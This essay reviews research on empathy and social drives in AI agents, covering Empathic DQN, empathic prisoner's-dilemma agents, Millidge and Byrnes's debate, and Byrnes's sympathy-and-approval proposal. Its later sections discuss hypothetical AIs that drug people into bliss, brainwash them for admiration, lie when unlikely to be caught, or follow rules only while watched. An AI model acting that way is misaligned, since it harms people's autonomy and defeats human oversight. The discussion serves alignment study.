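An older method does without expressions and has the learner imagine itself in the other's place. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, took inspiration from the golden rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you." Their system, Empathic DQN, extends a standard reinforcement learner that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. It swaps the learner and the other agent in its picture of the world and uses the learner's own value estimate to judge the swapped situation. It then takes a weighted average:

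selfishness × own value + (1 − selfishness) × value in the other's place

In one test, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a point for every step it stays in working order. In a collision, whichever comes from above or from the right harms the other. A purely selfish robot has a reason to run the cat over, because the cat is the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less. They took longer to learn, but eventually survived without hurting it. Their reward function contained no penalty for harming cats, but they had learned that collisions were bad for robots, and the swap extended this to the cat.

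In the other test, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery each one collects is worth 1 point to it, the second 0.9, and so on. A robot that already has four would get 0.6 from the next one, while a human with none would get 1. The batteries ended up most evenly divided when selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

Both tests work because the two agents need the same things. As Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge, a robot may find it rewarding to plug itself into a wall, and a cat won't. Empathic DQN would judge a cat beside a socket to be doing well. Two people can also disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting, which is the mistake that the younger toddlers made with the crackers. Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting others signal when something has hurt them, or adding inverse reinforcement learning to find out what they want.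 The second suggestion would bring back the problem of telling desires from mistakes. (Researchers have since tried a related idea, called self-other overlap, on language models.)

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that Empathic DQN could also fall short when the two agents had the same problem. They based their test on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal and nothing for saving anyone. It can get stuck in a vat itself, so it has experience of being trapped. Empathic DQN did well when the trapped person was close to its own route and poorly when a rescue required a detour.

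Tong and colleagues' own agent learns how well it could do under randomly generated goals, and uses this to judge another's situation. It rescued the person at least 99.5% of the time in all four layouts that included a person. Being stuck is bad for almost any goal, so this method depends less on the two agents wanting the same things. In that respect it resembles Cannell's idea of empowerment. It still requires that vats can trap the agent as well as the person.

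Their results also show that an agent with one component can lack the behavior another provides. In a layout where nobody was trapped and a vat stood in the way, an agent with only the empathy term smashed the vat almost every time to save a few steps. It left the vat standing only when the researchers added a separate penalty for damage. An agent with that penalty but no empathy term almost never rescued anyone.

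### Predicting a partner and valuing its welfare

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) separate knowledge from concern in a game where each agent can reciprocate the other's actions. Active inference is a theory that agents choose actions based on both how well they expect to satisfy their preferences and how much they expect to learn. In each round of the game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

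One part of the agent predicts the partner's next move. It keeps many guesses about the partner's character, such as how readily it returns a favour, and gives more weight to those that have predicted its moves well. Another part decides how much the partner's points matter. Apart from any value it puts on learning about the partner, the agent scores an action as

(1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points

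where λ runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure concern for the partner.

Albarracin and colleagues ran 25 games of 100 rounds for each pairing. Two agents with λ = 0 never both cooperated, whether or not they learned about each other. Two agents that learned about each other and had λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

The failure at λ = 0 follows from the set-up, as it did in the cognitive condition of the food-sharing world. These agents looked only one round ahead, and defecting earns more in that round whatever the partner does, so no prediction could have changed their choice.

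Agents with a little concern are a better test. Albarracin and colleagues paired agents of different kinds with a cooperative partner, whose λ was 0.7. At λ = 0.2, both sides cooperated in 1.8% of rounds if the agent didn't learn about its partner and 2.2% if it did. At λ = 0.4, the figures were 46.9% and 52.8%. These small gains may not come from better predictions, because the learning agents also got a bonus for moves that would help them learn more about the partner.

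The scoring rule helps explain why knowing that a partner is friendly has so little effect. If the partner defects, cooperating loses the agent 1 point and gives the partner 4, which is worthwhile if λ is above 0.2. If the partner cooperates, cooperating loses the agent 2 points and gives the partner only 3, which is worthwhile if λ is above 0.4. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore defect if it were certain that its partner would cooperate.

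It is unclear exactly where cooperation begins to rise sharply. Albarracin and colleagues describe another set of runs in similar terms, again with a partner at 0.7 and no learning, but in those runs both sides cooperated in about 49% of rounds at λ = 0.2. The conclusion that weakly empathic agents stay mostly uncooperative is therefore better supported for the lowest values of λ than for any precise threshold.

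Prediction did make a large difference when the agent looked further ahead and the partner copied the agent's last move. At λ = 0.3, planning two rounds ahead instead of one raised the agent's cooperation with this partner from 47% to 95% of rounds, and the agent also earned more. Knowledge of others can therefore lead an agent to help when helping benefits the agent itself. But this extra cooperation is only instrumental, and it would disappear if the partner stopped reciprocating. With a less responsive partner, looking further ahead slightly reduced cooperation.

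It can also be hard to tell what an agent values from how it plays this game. Albarracin and colleagues tested agents that wanted their partners to lose points. When two of these agents played each other, both defected in 100% of rounds. For pairs of selfish agents, which were indifferent to their partners' points, the figure was 99.9%, so an observer could hardly have told the two kinds apart.

### How much should the other count?

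How much concern an agent needs before it helps depends on how much it gives up by helping. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, it gives up little. In the row of squares, fetching and delivering food takes about ten steps, and each meal sustains an agent for 33. Their coupling weight of 0.5 gives the partner a third of the total weight, equivalent to λ = 0.33. In the prisoner's dilemma, two learning agents both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at λ = 0.3 and 53% at λ = 0.4. So the degree of concern that reliably feeds a hungry partner would produce cooperation in only some rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

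Sanyal's food-sharing test is more demanding than Yoshida and Man's because the agent has a single meal, which would give either agent about the same amount of energy. It gave the meal away only when the coupling weight reached about 0.91. In a second test, where it had to carry food along a corridor, a weight of 0.25 was enough when moving and staying alive used little energy. When they used more energy, the agent didn't help at any weight Sanyal tried.

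A high weight on the partner's payoff can leave an agent open to exploitation. Albarracin and colleagues tested an agent with λ = 0.6 against one that always defected. The agent learned to predict the defections almost perfectly but kept cooperating, earning nothing while its partner earned 5 points a round. Under its own scoring, cooperating was the better choice, because 0.6 × 5 = 3 is more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

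Whether this is a fault depends on what the agent is for. A care robot should keep helping a patient who never thanks it. But if it gave everyone the same weight, it might hand the patient's savings to a caller who pretended to need money. Albarracin and colleagues suggest adjusting λ to the partner's behaviour, but they haven't yet built this. It would protect the agent from exploitation, but if the agent's concern depended on being repaid, it would give the least help to people with little to offer.

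In all these experiments, a researcher chose how much the other agent would count. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that their model can show what such concern does but not where it comes from, so whether an agent could develop it without a designer putting it there remains an open question.

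## Would empathy arise without being built in?

In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that learning about one's own pain and pleasure can produce a basic form of empathy as a side effect. If so, part of an AI's concern for people could arise without designers building it in. Steven Byrnes thinks that further learning would quickly remove this empathy, in which case designers would have to find out what sustains concern for others in humans and build something similar.

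### How one's own pain could spill over

A brain receives only a few kinds of reward signal, such as pain or the taste of food, but it can represent an enormous number of situations, most of which it will never experience. It therefore has to estimate how rewarding unfamiliar situations would be, including ones it only imagines while planning. Millidge calls the part that does this a reward model. It acts as a learned value estimate, because it influences what the learner seeks and avoids.

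An efficient learner also reuses its concepts, so it represents "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" in similar ways. To keep the two completely separate, it would need one copy of every concept for itself and another for everyone else, which would take at least twice as much storage and experience.

Suppose the learner has been injured often enough to value another injury at −10. Because it represents an injury to you in a similar way to its own, it might value yours at −6. It would then give up a reward of 5 to prevent your injury, even though its reward function covers only its own body. Millidge describes this as the reward model generalising wrongly.

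He thinks the same overlap explains mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. On his account, these cells simply represent the action, whoever performs it. He also expects learners to have more empathy for creatures that resemble them. Empathy might grow as learners become more capable, although he notes that a more capable learner might also make finer distinctions.

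Millidge agrees that theory of mind alone does not produce concern for others. He argues that concern comes from the value estimate, which the learner needs anyway for its own purposes.

### Tofu and feta

In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes compares this spillover to a child's first sight of feta. A child who loves tofu may feel good about feta because it looks similar, but that feeling ends with the first bite. Adults who know both foods have separate opinions about them, so liking tofu doesn't make them like feta.

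Byrnes gives the example of eating tofu and watching a friend eat it. Someone who only watches tastes nothing and stays hungry. Their picture of the world must already distinguish the two cases, since otherwise they couldn't predict who will feel full or who needs to chew. Byrnes thinks learning can therefore attach a different value to each.

A standard rule for updating a value estimate, V, shows how this would happen:

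V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the learner receives and α sets how fast it learns. In the example above, the learner values your injury at −6. But your injury doesn't hurt the learner, so r is 0. If α is 0.2, the estimate moves to −4.8 after one experience and to about −0.6 after ten. The estimate for the learner's own injuries stays near −10, because those keep hurting.

Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else get one. He also accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness always uses some of the same neurons as being happy, but he denies that this overlap in concepts provides a lasting motive.

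Adults still wince when they see someone take a punch to the stomach. Byrnes's explanation is that tensing one's muscles takes little effort. If a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow 2% of the time, it is worth tensing fifty times to be ready once, so the brain should learn only slowly from false alarms. This is a reasonable explanation of a wince, but not of why people make large sacrifices for each other, which Byrnes thinks requires a specific evolved mechanism.

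Byrnes had raised a similar objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, and Millidge replied that people do lose some empathy with experience. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another part of the brain may use the signal before learning removes it. That part might check whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. He agreed with other commenters that strong training pressure would probably remove the effect, but he hoped that designers could use it as a starting point and strengthen it.

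This reply removes most of the benefit to a designer, because the extra mechanism determines whether a learner shares someone's happiness or resents it, and somebody would have to specify how it does so. Byrnes's objection also seems right for any learner that sees many examples of other people's pain and keeps learning, but it is weaker where examples are rare or learning stops. Byrnes notes that human desires keep changing in response to reward, unlike those of a system that learns only before its release. Such a system might keep some spillover, but its designers wouldn't have chosen how much.

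### Does simulating people bring concern with it?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay expected a different argument. Other people are hard to predict, but everyone's own brain is a very good simulator of a human. Simulating someone else's situation activates some of the same feelings, which leads to empathy.

Byrnes replied that a brain can notice why something is good or bad. Someone who enjoys the feeling of a fork sliding into tofu has reason to expect the same pleasure from feta, but someone who only likes the taste of tofu doesn't. Similarly, people dislike being punched because it hurts, and that reason doesn't apply when the punch lands on someone else. Another commenter described coming from behind in a strategy game, vividly imagining the opponent's dismay, and chuckling with glee. The commenter presumably imagined the dismay accurately but felt the opposite.

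A third commenter suggested that no error needs correcting. Among very social animals, others' welfare often predicts one's own, so a learner would be right to value it. Byrnes answered that such concern should end once it stops benefiting the learner. He gave the example of driving, which he wasn't allowed to do as a child but started as soon as he was old enough, without any lingering sense that it was wrong. In the experiments led by Yi Zhang, people went on favouring a cartoon character after its happiness had stopped earning them points. This is only slight evidence against Byrnes, because the participants were adults who already cared about others.

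Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, is more hopeful about simulation. Two people carrying a table usually know without speaking who should take which end, because each can predict what the other would prefer. Sotala thinks people run simulations like this in almost every social situation. Caring would then need only one small addition, a reward for the person simulating when the simulated person gets what they want. For example, a friend of his collected dolls. They don't interest him, but imagining her pleasure at a new one makes him happy.

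Sotala suspects that ordinary simulation of other people already produces a weak form of this motive, since people enjoy holding a door for a stranger or moving in step with a dance partner. An AI has to simulate people well to follow their instructions, so if he is right, it would acquire most of what it needs to care about them.

In the comments on Sotala's essay, Byrnes objected that the same argument applies to any goal. An advanced AI will understand the concept of not killing everyone, and it too would need only a small addition to value it. The hard part is working out what to add. Sotala replied that the addition might emerge in systems that learn to predict and please people, much as a grasp of language emerged from training on text, but he didn't know which architecture and reward function would produce it. His examples can't settle whether it would emerge, because people who enjoy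 holding doors already have whatever social drives evolution gave them. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulations, the addition was a single term in the reward function, but agents without it rarely fed their partners.

### A shortcut that an AI may lack

Yudkowsky and Soares also trace human empathy to simulation, but they regard it as a lucky shortcut that worked because human brains are much alike. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that evolution may later have reused the same machinery to give people a model of themselves.

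Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, can't use this shortcut. An AI can't discover that stubbing a toe hurts by imagining stubbing its own, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting an AI to have empathy to expecting robot arms to be full of blood. A mechanical arm does the work of a human arm without the blood that a human arm needs.

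Sotala anticipates part of this objection. He points out that language models simulate people fairly well with a very different architecture, and that some autistic people understand others through explicit reasoning instead of the usual intuitions. These are good examples of understanding people without the shortcut, but they don't show that a system would share anyone's feelings.

The shortcut matters less for Millidge's argument, which requires only that a learner use the same concepts for itself and for others. Millidge expects an AI trained on human writing to understand human experience well, which might bring its concepts for itself and for humans closer together. But he recognises that existing in a data centre would be very unlike living in a single body. Spillover also has to start from something the AI has learned to seek or avoid for itself. If it were punished only for failing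 at tasks, it might come to dislike other people's failures at tasks but still be indifferent to their grief.

### Making concern last

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes explains how an innate drive could produce lasting concern, even in cases evolution couldn't specify. He starts with the example of a large spider. Genes can build a circuit that recognises a spider in view and issues a punishment signal, but not one that directly detects a spider hidden behind the sofa. The two situations are linked only by their similar meaning.

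Suppose the brain generalises only in its learned value estimate, after it has computed the reward. Someone who knows about the hidden spider will dread it at first. But she receives no punishment while the spider is out of view, so the estimate moves towards zero, and she learns that closing her eyes solves the problem.

If the brain also generalises before it computes the reward, a learned predictor detects the resemblance between the hidden spider and a visible one, and feeds into the circuit that issues punishment. The hidden spider then causes a real punishment signal, as the value estimate predicted, so there is no error to correct and the fear lasts.

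Byrnes distinguishes four kinds of social reward and thinks one of them, sympathy, works in the same way. A person can feel bad about a friend who is suffering in another country because the thought of it sets off a real signal. In the earlier calculation, if your injury caused the learner a punishment of −4, its estimate would settle at −4 instead of 0.

The brain circuit he proposes is still a hypothesis. A designer who copied it would have to put the predictor in the right place and decide when it should learn. If the predictor kept learning that hidden spiders are not in view, it would stop responding to them.

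In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) made concern last by controlling this. They gave each agent a model of its own rewards and had it apply the model to what happened to others. In one game with five agents, a door opens only if at least three of them pull a lever at the same moment. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the door when it opens gains 10. Ordinary learners never learned to pull. The best of the new agents reached the highest possible total of 17 points, with three agents pulling and two waiting (2 × 10 − 3).

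Each agent's model learned only from that agent's own experience, so it was never corrected for predicting that another agent's escape would benefit the observer. Mohamed and colleagues fed the models' estimates into the agents' rewards or into the rule that updated their behaviour. They also centred each observation on the agent it belonged to, which made it easy to judge another's situation as one's own, and in most of the experiments all the agents wanted the same things. The ordinary learners had no such model, so the comparison doesn't test whether spillover would arise unaided. It does show that spillover can support cooperation that requires an agent to give something up, when designers protect the spillover from correction and connect it to what the agent learns to do.

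### Mirror neurons in a small network

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for overlap between self and other in small neural networks. The networks learned a game in which two players, Frog and Toad, move along a path and can run out of energy on rough ground. A player that runs out is stuck until it catches a fly or the other player helps, and neither can get far while the other is stuck. Wyrick generated about six million game states and used a program to label each with roughly the best move for Frog. Wyrick then trained networks in 50 different set-ups to predict the labels, saving more than 3,500 versions of them during training.

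To score a neuron, Wyrick measured how much its average activity rose when only Frog was in distress and when only Toad was, and took the smaller increase. For example, one neuron's activity rose by 0.037 for Toad and by more for Frog, so it scored 0.037. A network's index is the average score of all its neurons. In the network that Wyrick examined most closely, four of the 17 neurons in the first layer responded clearly to distress in either player.

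The index peaked early in training and then fell steadily while the networks kept improving. This is roughly what we would expect if learners distinguish self from other more as they get better at a task. Byrnes's account doesn't require this much separation, since he expects the overlap in concepts to last.

The overlap also didn't lead directly to helping. The neuron that received most of the shared distress signals mainly triggered a leap forward, which gets Frog off rough ground. One route to helping relied on neurons that distinguished between the two players, and another combined their signals with the shared distress signals. Shared distress alone therefore led the network to act for Frog's benefit.

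The study is weak evidence about whether empathy arises without being built in. The labels already specified when to help, and helping a stuck partner was usually good for Frog. The game used the same code for distress in either player, so some of the overlap was there from the start. The networks also learned from labels instead of rewards, so they had no value estimate that could spill over.

### What would tell the two sides apart

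Some of the evidence for Millidge's view fits Byrnes's equally well. People tend to feel more for species more closely related to humans, as Millidge predicts, but an innate drive might also respond more strongly to faces and cries like our own. Empathy also seems to be widespread among mammals, but they share both a way of learning and innate drives, so either could explain it.

Seeing how a response changes with experience is more informative. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch, 2022) describes an experiment in which rats watched another rat receive sugar pellets. At first the watching rats made calls associated with pleasure, but after several trials they made more calls associated with distress. Their release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward, followed the same course. This looks like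 a spillover that learning removed. But the rats may have hoped at first that the pellets were for them, and on Byrnes's account adult rats should have stopped confusing themselves with others long before.

In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, Lichtenberg, Lee and colleagues (2018) recorded dopamine in eight rats. A sound signalled a pellet or a shock, and a light then showed which of two rats would get it. Dopamine rose at the sound for a pellet. Vázquez and colleagues report that it fell back once the light showed that the pellet would go to the other rat. Dopamine even rose when the other rat got the shock. But in a second task, rats pressed a lever for sugar less often if pressing it also shocked their neighbour.

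The rats distinguished their own rewards from another rat's and still gave up some of their own when this spared the other rat pain. This counts against the idea that their reluctance to hurt it came from confusing its rewards with their own, and fits better with a separate source of concern. But being near a rat in pain may also be frightening, so the rats may have been protecting themselves.

Millidge attributes psychopathy to a general fault in learning what is rewarding or punishing, citing the risk-taking and poor emotional control that often come with it. But if concern for others depends on its own innate drive, that drive could fail while the rest of the system works normally. In James Blair's study, prisoners with psychopathy reacted weakly to pictures of distress but normally to threatening ones, which fits this second explanation better. However, many people with psychopathy also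 learn poorly from punishment, as Millidge's account predicts.

An artificial learner would allow a cleaner test. Yoshida and Man's simulation included agents that could see a partner's hunger but had no stake in it, but these aren't a good test because the simulation represented each agent's energy separately, leaving little room for overlap. Researchers would need a learner that has a purely selfish reward function and uses the same rich concepts for itself and others. Throughout training, they could repeatedly offer it chances to prevent another agent's injury by giving up a little reward and getting nothing in return. On Byrnes's account, any willingness to help would appear early and disappear as the learner saw more injuries that didn't hurt it. If that willingness lasted long after the learner could reliably tell itself from others, with no mechanism to protect the willingness, Millidge's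 original argument would look much stronger.

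## Are desire and empathy enough for moral values?

Suppose designers succeed in building an AI that works out what people want and continues to be moved by how they feel. Most people do both, yet they also neglect strangers, favour their friends and sometimes try to run someone else's life for that person's own good. Some of this behaviour results from empathy itself.

### The case against relying on empathy

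The psychologist Paul Bloom, one of the researchers behind the 2007 experiment with babies and the hill, made the best-known case against empathy in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means affective empathy, or feeling what you think someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People also tend to feel it for those who are nearby, attractive or like themselves.

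One of his examples is an experiment that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1995. Participants heard about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her more comfortable, and participants could move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective.

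Byrnes sees some truth in Bloom's book. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that someone too eager to make one person feel better may harm somebody else, or leave the same person worse off later. For example, a father who can't bear to see his daughter cry might cancel her vaccination.

Bloom recommends "rational compassion", which means wanting others to do well without having to share their feelings. This is close to caring without affective empathy. His case is strong where people have to choose between competing claims, as with the waiting list, but it is a weaker reason to leave shared feelings out of an agent altogether, because they may be part of how people come to care. People with psychopathy share others' distress much less than most people do, and this doesn't seem to make them more compassionate.

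People can also avoid the feeling. The agents in Yoshida and Man's simulations had no way to stop looking at a hungry partner, but a person can think about something else. Byrnes adds that people can see the sufferer as a sort of machine, an enemy, or someone who doesn't matter much, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Since sharing another person's pain is unpleasant, people have an incentive to do all of these, and he thinks this explains some dehumanization. He is puzzled that anyone ever does pay attention to a suffering friend.

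A designer might not be able to fix this with stronger sympathy, because it could make the AI look away from distress more often. In a comment on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes compares someone else's distress to litter in a park. Most people would pick up one piece, but if rubbish covered the ground, they would go and sit somewhere else.

People can also feel sympathy for things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Whether that was a mistake depends on what can suffer, and feeling sorry for something doesn't show whether it can.

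The failure that matters most for a powerful AI is the urge to make people happier against their will. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives us some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put him in a machine that feeds him pleasant experiences. He thinks it once gave people a motive for lobotomies. An AI that sincerely wanted the friend to feel better could drug him or put him in the machine even if it knew he would refuse.

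### One circuit, four rewards

Byrnes has tried to work out which part of the brain's reward system stops most people from drugging their friends. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and builds a model of the world from experience. Genes specify the wiring of the steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which produces rewards such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses this division. It compares the learning part to an artificial neural network, which can learn almost anything, while the steering part determines what the learning part has to learn.

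The division creates a puzzle about social feelings. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. Your cortex represents this as a learned pattern of activity, with no label that the steering part could use to identify it. Yet the news is rewarding, and more so than if it had been about someone else, even though your genes can't contain any information about Xiu.

In Byrnes's proposed solution, innate detectors for things like faces and voices set off a signal that roughly means you are thinking about another person. Learned predictors, like the one that responds to a spider hidden behind the sofa, also set it off when the person is only in your thoughts. The signal then makes the brain ignore the state of its own body for a fraction of a second. During that moment, any feeling the cortex represents is probably the other person's. The steering part of the brain can interpret that feeling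 because other predictors have already learned which patterns in the cortex go with your own pain and pleasure.

Two further settings turn this reading into a reward. One records whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and the other how much the encounter matters to you, which the brain tracks through physical arousal. Leaving out a lot of detail,

reward = side × importance × how the other person seems to feel

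where side is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a friend's disappointment counts as −2 and the importance is 3, the reward is −6. The same disappointment in an enemy gives +6. Byrnes calls this the compassion and spite circuit.

He then argues that the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or says your name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. The feelings it picks up are therefore often feelings *about* you. This gives four kinds of reward:

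| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

Byrnes is sure that the brain divides into two parts, but he describes his examples of specific social instincts as "much more new and speculative". As far as he knows, nobody has found the neurons that are supposed to record who is a friend. In some experiments, rats free a trapped rat only if they are friendly towards it. This is consistent with his proposed circuit, but he concedes that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

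He suggests that the root cause of psychopathy is low arousal, which would weaken all four rewards without affecting drives like hunger. But the psychopathic prisoners in James Blair's study reacted normally to threatening pictures, and generally low arousal should have weakened that reaction too.

The two-by-two table is useful even if the circuit turns out to be wrong, because it separates wanting people to feel good from wanting them to think well of you. The word "empathy" tends to cover both motives, but they lead to very different behaviour.

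### What approval adds

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes asks what would happen if programmers gave these drives to an AI. He expects that an agent with only the sympathy drive would maximize pleasure. Its reward would depend only on how people seem to feel, so it would learn to want as many good feelings as possible, however they are produced. A weak agent might tell jokes, but a very powerful one might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something that feels more pleasure for the same resources. This outcome is much the same as that of Yudkowsky's happiness maximizer, though the designers started from a kind motive.

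An agent that wants people's approval has a reason not to strap them to tables, since people generally disapprove of that. By itself, this would only be a reason not to get caught. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval affects humans even when no one is watching, because the brain can produce the reward from a thought, such as imagining that your friends are impressed. He wouldn't be surprised if some people did this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks the feeling they get from it is what we call pride. Someone whose friends admire honesty can therefore enjoy being honest while alone.

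On this account, approval also largely determines which desires people endorse. For example, a man who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will regret the evenings he spent on "this dumb book" if his friends admire walkers, but will blame his restlessness for the walks if they admire readers. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes argues that what we call our true desires are mostly the ones that would impress the people we look up to, if they could read our minds. That would explain why an addict might wish not to want the drug.

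It would also explain why ordinary rewards don't produce pride. If a programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to want her to *notice* it following the rules, but to have no objection to breaking them when she won't find out. In humans, the thought itself triggers the reward, even when they are alone.

Other research supports parts of this. Sznycer (2019), in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions*, reviews evidence that pride motivates people to do what others value, while guilt leads them to make up for having given too little weight to someone's welfare. UC Santa Barbara reports a study across several countries in which Japanese participants' pride closely tracked what people valued both in Japan and abroad. These findings connect pride with approval, but they don't favour a single circuit, because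 Sznycer treats pride, shame and guilt as separate adaptations. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have helped to pass on norms by acting as reward and punishment since early in human history.

Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival explanation, in which people have psychological machinery specifically for learning local norms, following them and punishing those who don't. Punishment is hard for Byrnes to explain. A reader of *Social drives 2* pointed out that scolding a liar wins approval only where people already take scolding as a sign that you value honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first got angry when others made life worse for them, as when one sister wants pizza and the other holds out for sushi. Onlookers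 learned that anger shows what a person cares about, so getting angry at liars became a way to impress people who care about honesty. This is plausible, but a similar story would be easy to invent for almost any practice.

A drawback of getting morals from approval is that they depend on whose approval you want. Byrnes lists flattery, blame-dodging and status-seeking among the effects of wanting approval, and says it can lead people to value honesty, ruthlessness or baggy jeans.

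### Moving the drives into a machine

Byrnes's 2026 assessment concerns a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet and would learn the way the human cortex does. He imagines that a team has built one, that it is ruthless, and that the team asks him what reward function to write. He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". This might cause trouble, because an AI without spite may be worse at recognising it in people, and he wonders whether the AI would need a little spite during training. He then discusses three ways sympathy and approval could go wrong.

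The first risk is that the AI might care about the wrong things. The detectors that make humans care about others respond to faces, speech, gait and touch. They reliably include family and exclude bacteria, but people disagree about flies, and someone may start to care about bees after reading a blog post. Programmers could build similar detectors for an AI and would have more control over them than evolution did. Byrnes leans towards tuning them to people only, so that animals would do well to the extent that people want them to. He says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. This is a major qualification, because most animals whose welfare depends on humans are on farms, where treating them better does require sacrifice.

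The second worry is that approval may keep agents honest only if they have roughly equal power. Byrnes went back and forth on this for a long time and presents it as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist first argues that a desire for status could be dangerous. An AI that wanted admiration and had enough power could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Honesty may be no safer. When Byrnes feels tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligent AI could find lies for which being caught was practically inconceivable, so nothing would stop it from telling them.

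The optimist answers that pride doesn't work like this. People can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. The pessimist partly agrees for the short term but thinks that pride needs occasional contact with real approval and shame. People do start thinking and behaving badly when they are isolated or when nobody can check their power. The optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for about thirty years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. The example is debatable because Lee's government held political opponents for years without trial, and he never had anything like the power a superintelligence would have over humans.

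A closer look at the fear of being caught gives a better argument. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. If he feared only disapproval, the public disagreement should worry him more. He concludes that he is protecting his image of himself as honest. An AI that only feared being caught would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan.

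He concludes that virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in "a certain kind of setup". His example shows that one man's honesty doesn't follow the immediate reactions of the people around him, but not whether it would last if the man had never depended on anyone. An AI far more powerful than people might be in that position.

Byrnes's third worry is that sympathy and pride could conflict. Sympathy gives an agent a goal for how the world should turn out, while pride mostly concerns how the agent itself behaves. An AI with both might obey every social norm while slowly shifting the norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. The optimist replies that an AI with any foresight would notice this and disapprove of itself. The optimist also argues that, since sympathy would override every other motive if it were very strong and do nothing if it were very weak, some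 strength in between should have a useful effect without taking over.

A small calculation shows why that middle range could be hard to hit. Suppose an AI scores each plan as

w × pleasure + approval

where w is the strength of its sympathy. Helping people on their own terms produces 5 units of pleasure and 10 of approval. Drugging them produces 100 of pleasure and −10 of approval. The AI helps if 5w + 10 is greater than 100w − 10, which means that w has to be below about 0.21. If the AI later finds a way to produce 10,000 units of pleasure, w has to be below about 0.002, and sympathy that weak would hardly affect its everyday choices. So a setting that was safe in testing could become unsafe as the AI grew more capable. The optimist could object that real disapproval would grow along with the outrage, or that pride rules some acts out instead of putting a price on them. Either would help,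 but designers would have to make sure of it.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith also worries that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its other principles happen not to forbid. But he doubts that those principles have to resemble human ones. He thinks they only have to produce safe behaviour in situations where the AI could do something dangerous. If he is right, designers may not need to give the AI a copy of human pride, and so may avoid the problem of whose approval it wants.

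That problem is serious for Byrnes's own plan. Suppose programmers make the AI want the approval of someone called Hugh. Hugh's approval won't always be a response to honesty, so the AI is likely to learn to win it by *seeming* honest. Byrnes prefers that pride grow out of something the AI already enjoys, as a man who loves wine may come to take pride in being a connoisseur. An AI that hated being confused and loved understanding things might come to take pride in being truthful and clear. It could then advise people frankly on how to deal with dangerous AI.

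He thinks he became scrupulously honest in this way himself, though he is unsure exactly how it happened and how far such an AI's values should be free to change. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he likes the alternatives even less. One person's introspection is weak evidence that the plan would work. Many scientists love solving problems and want their colleagues' respect, but some of them still fake their data.

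### Standards for judging desires

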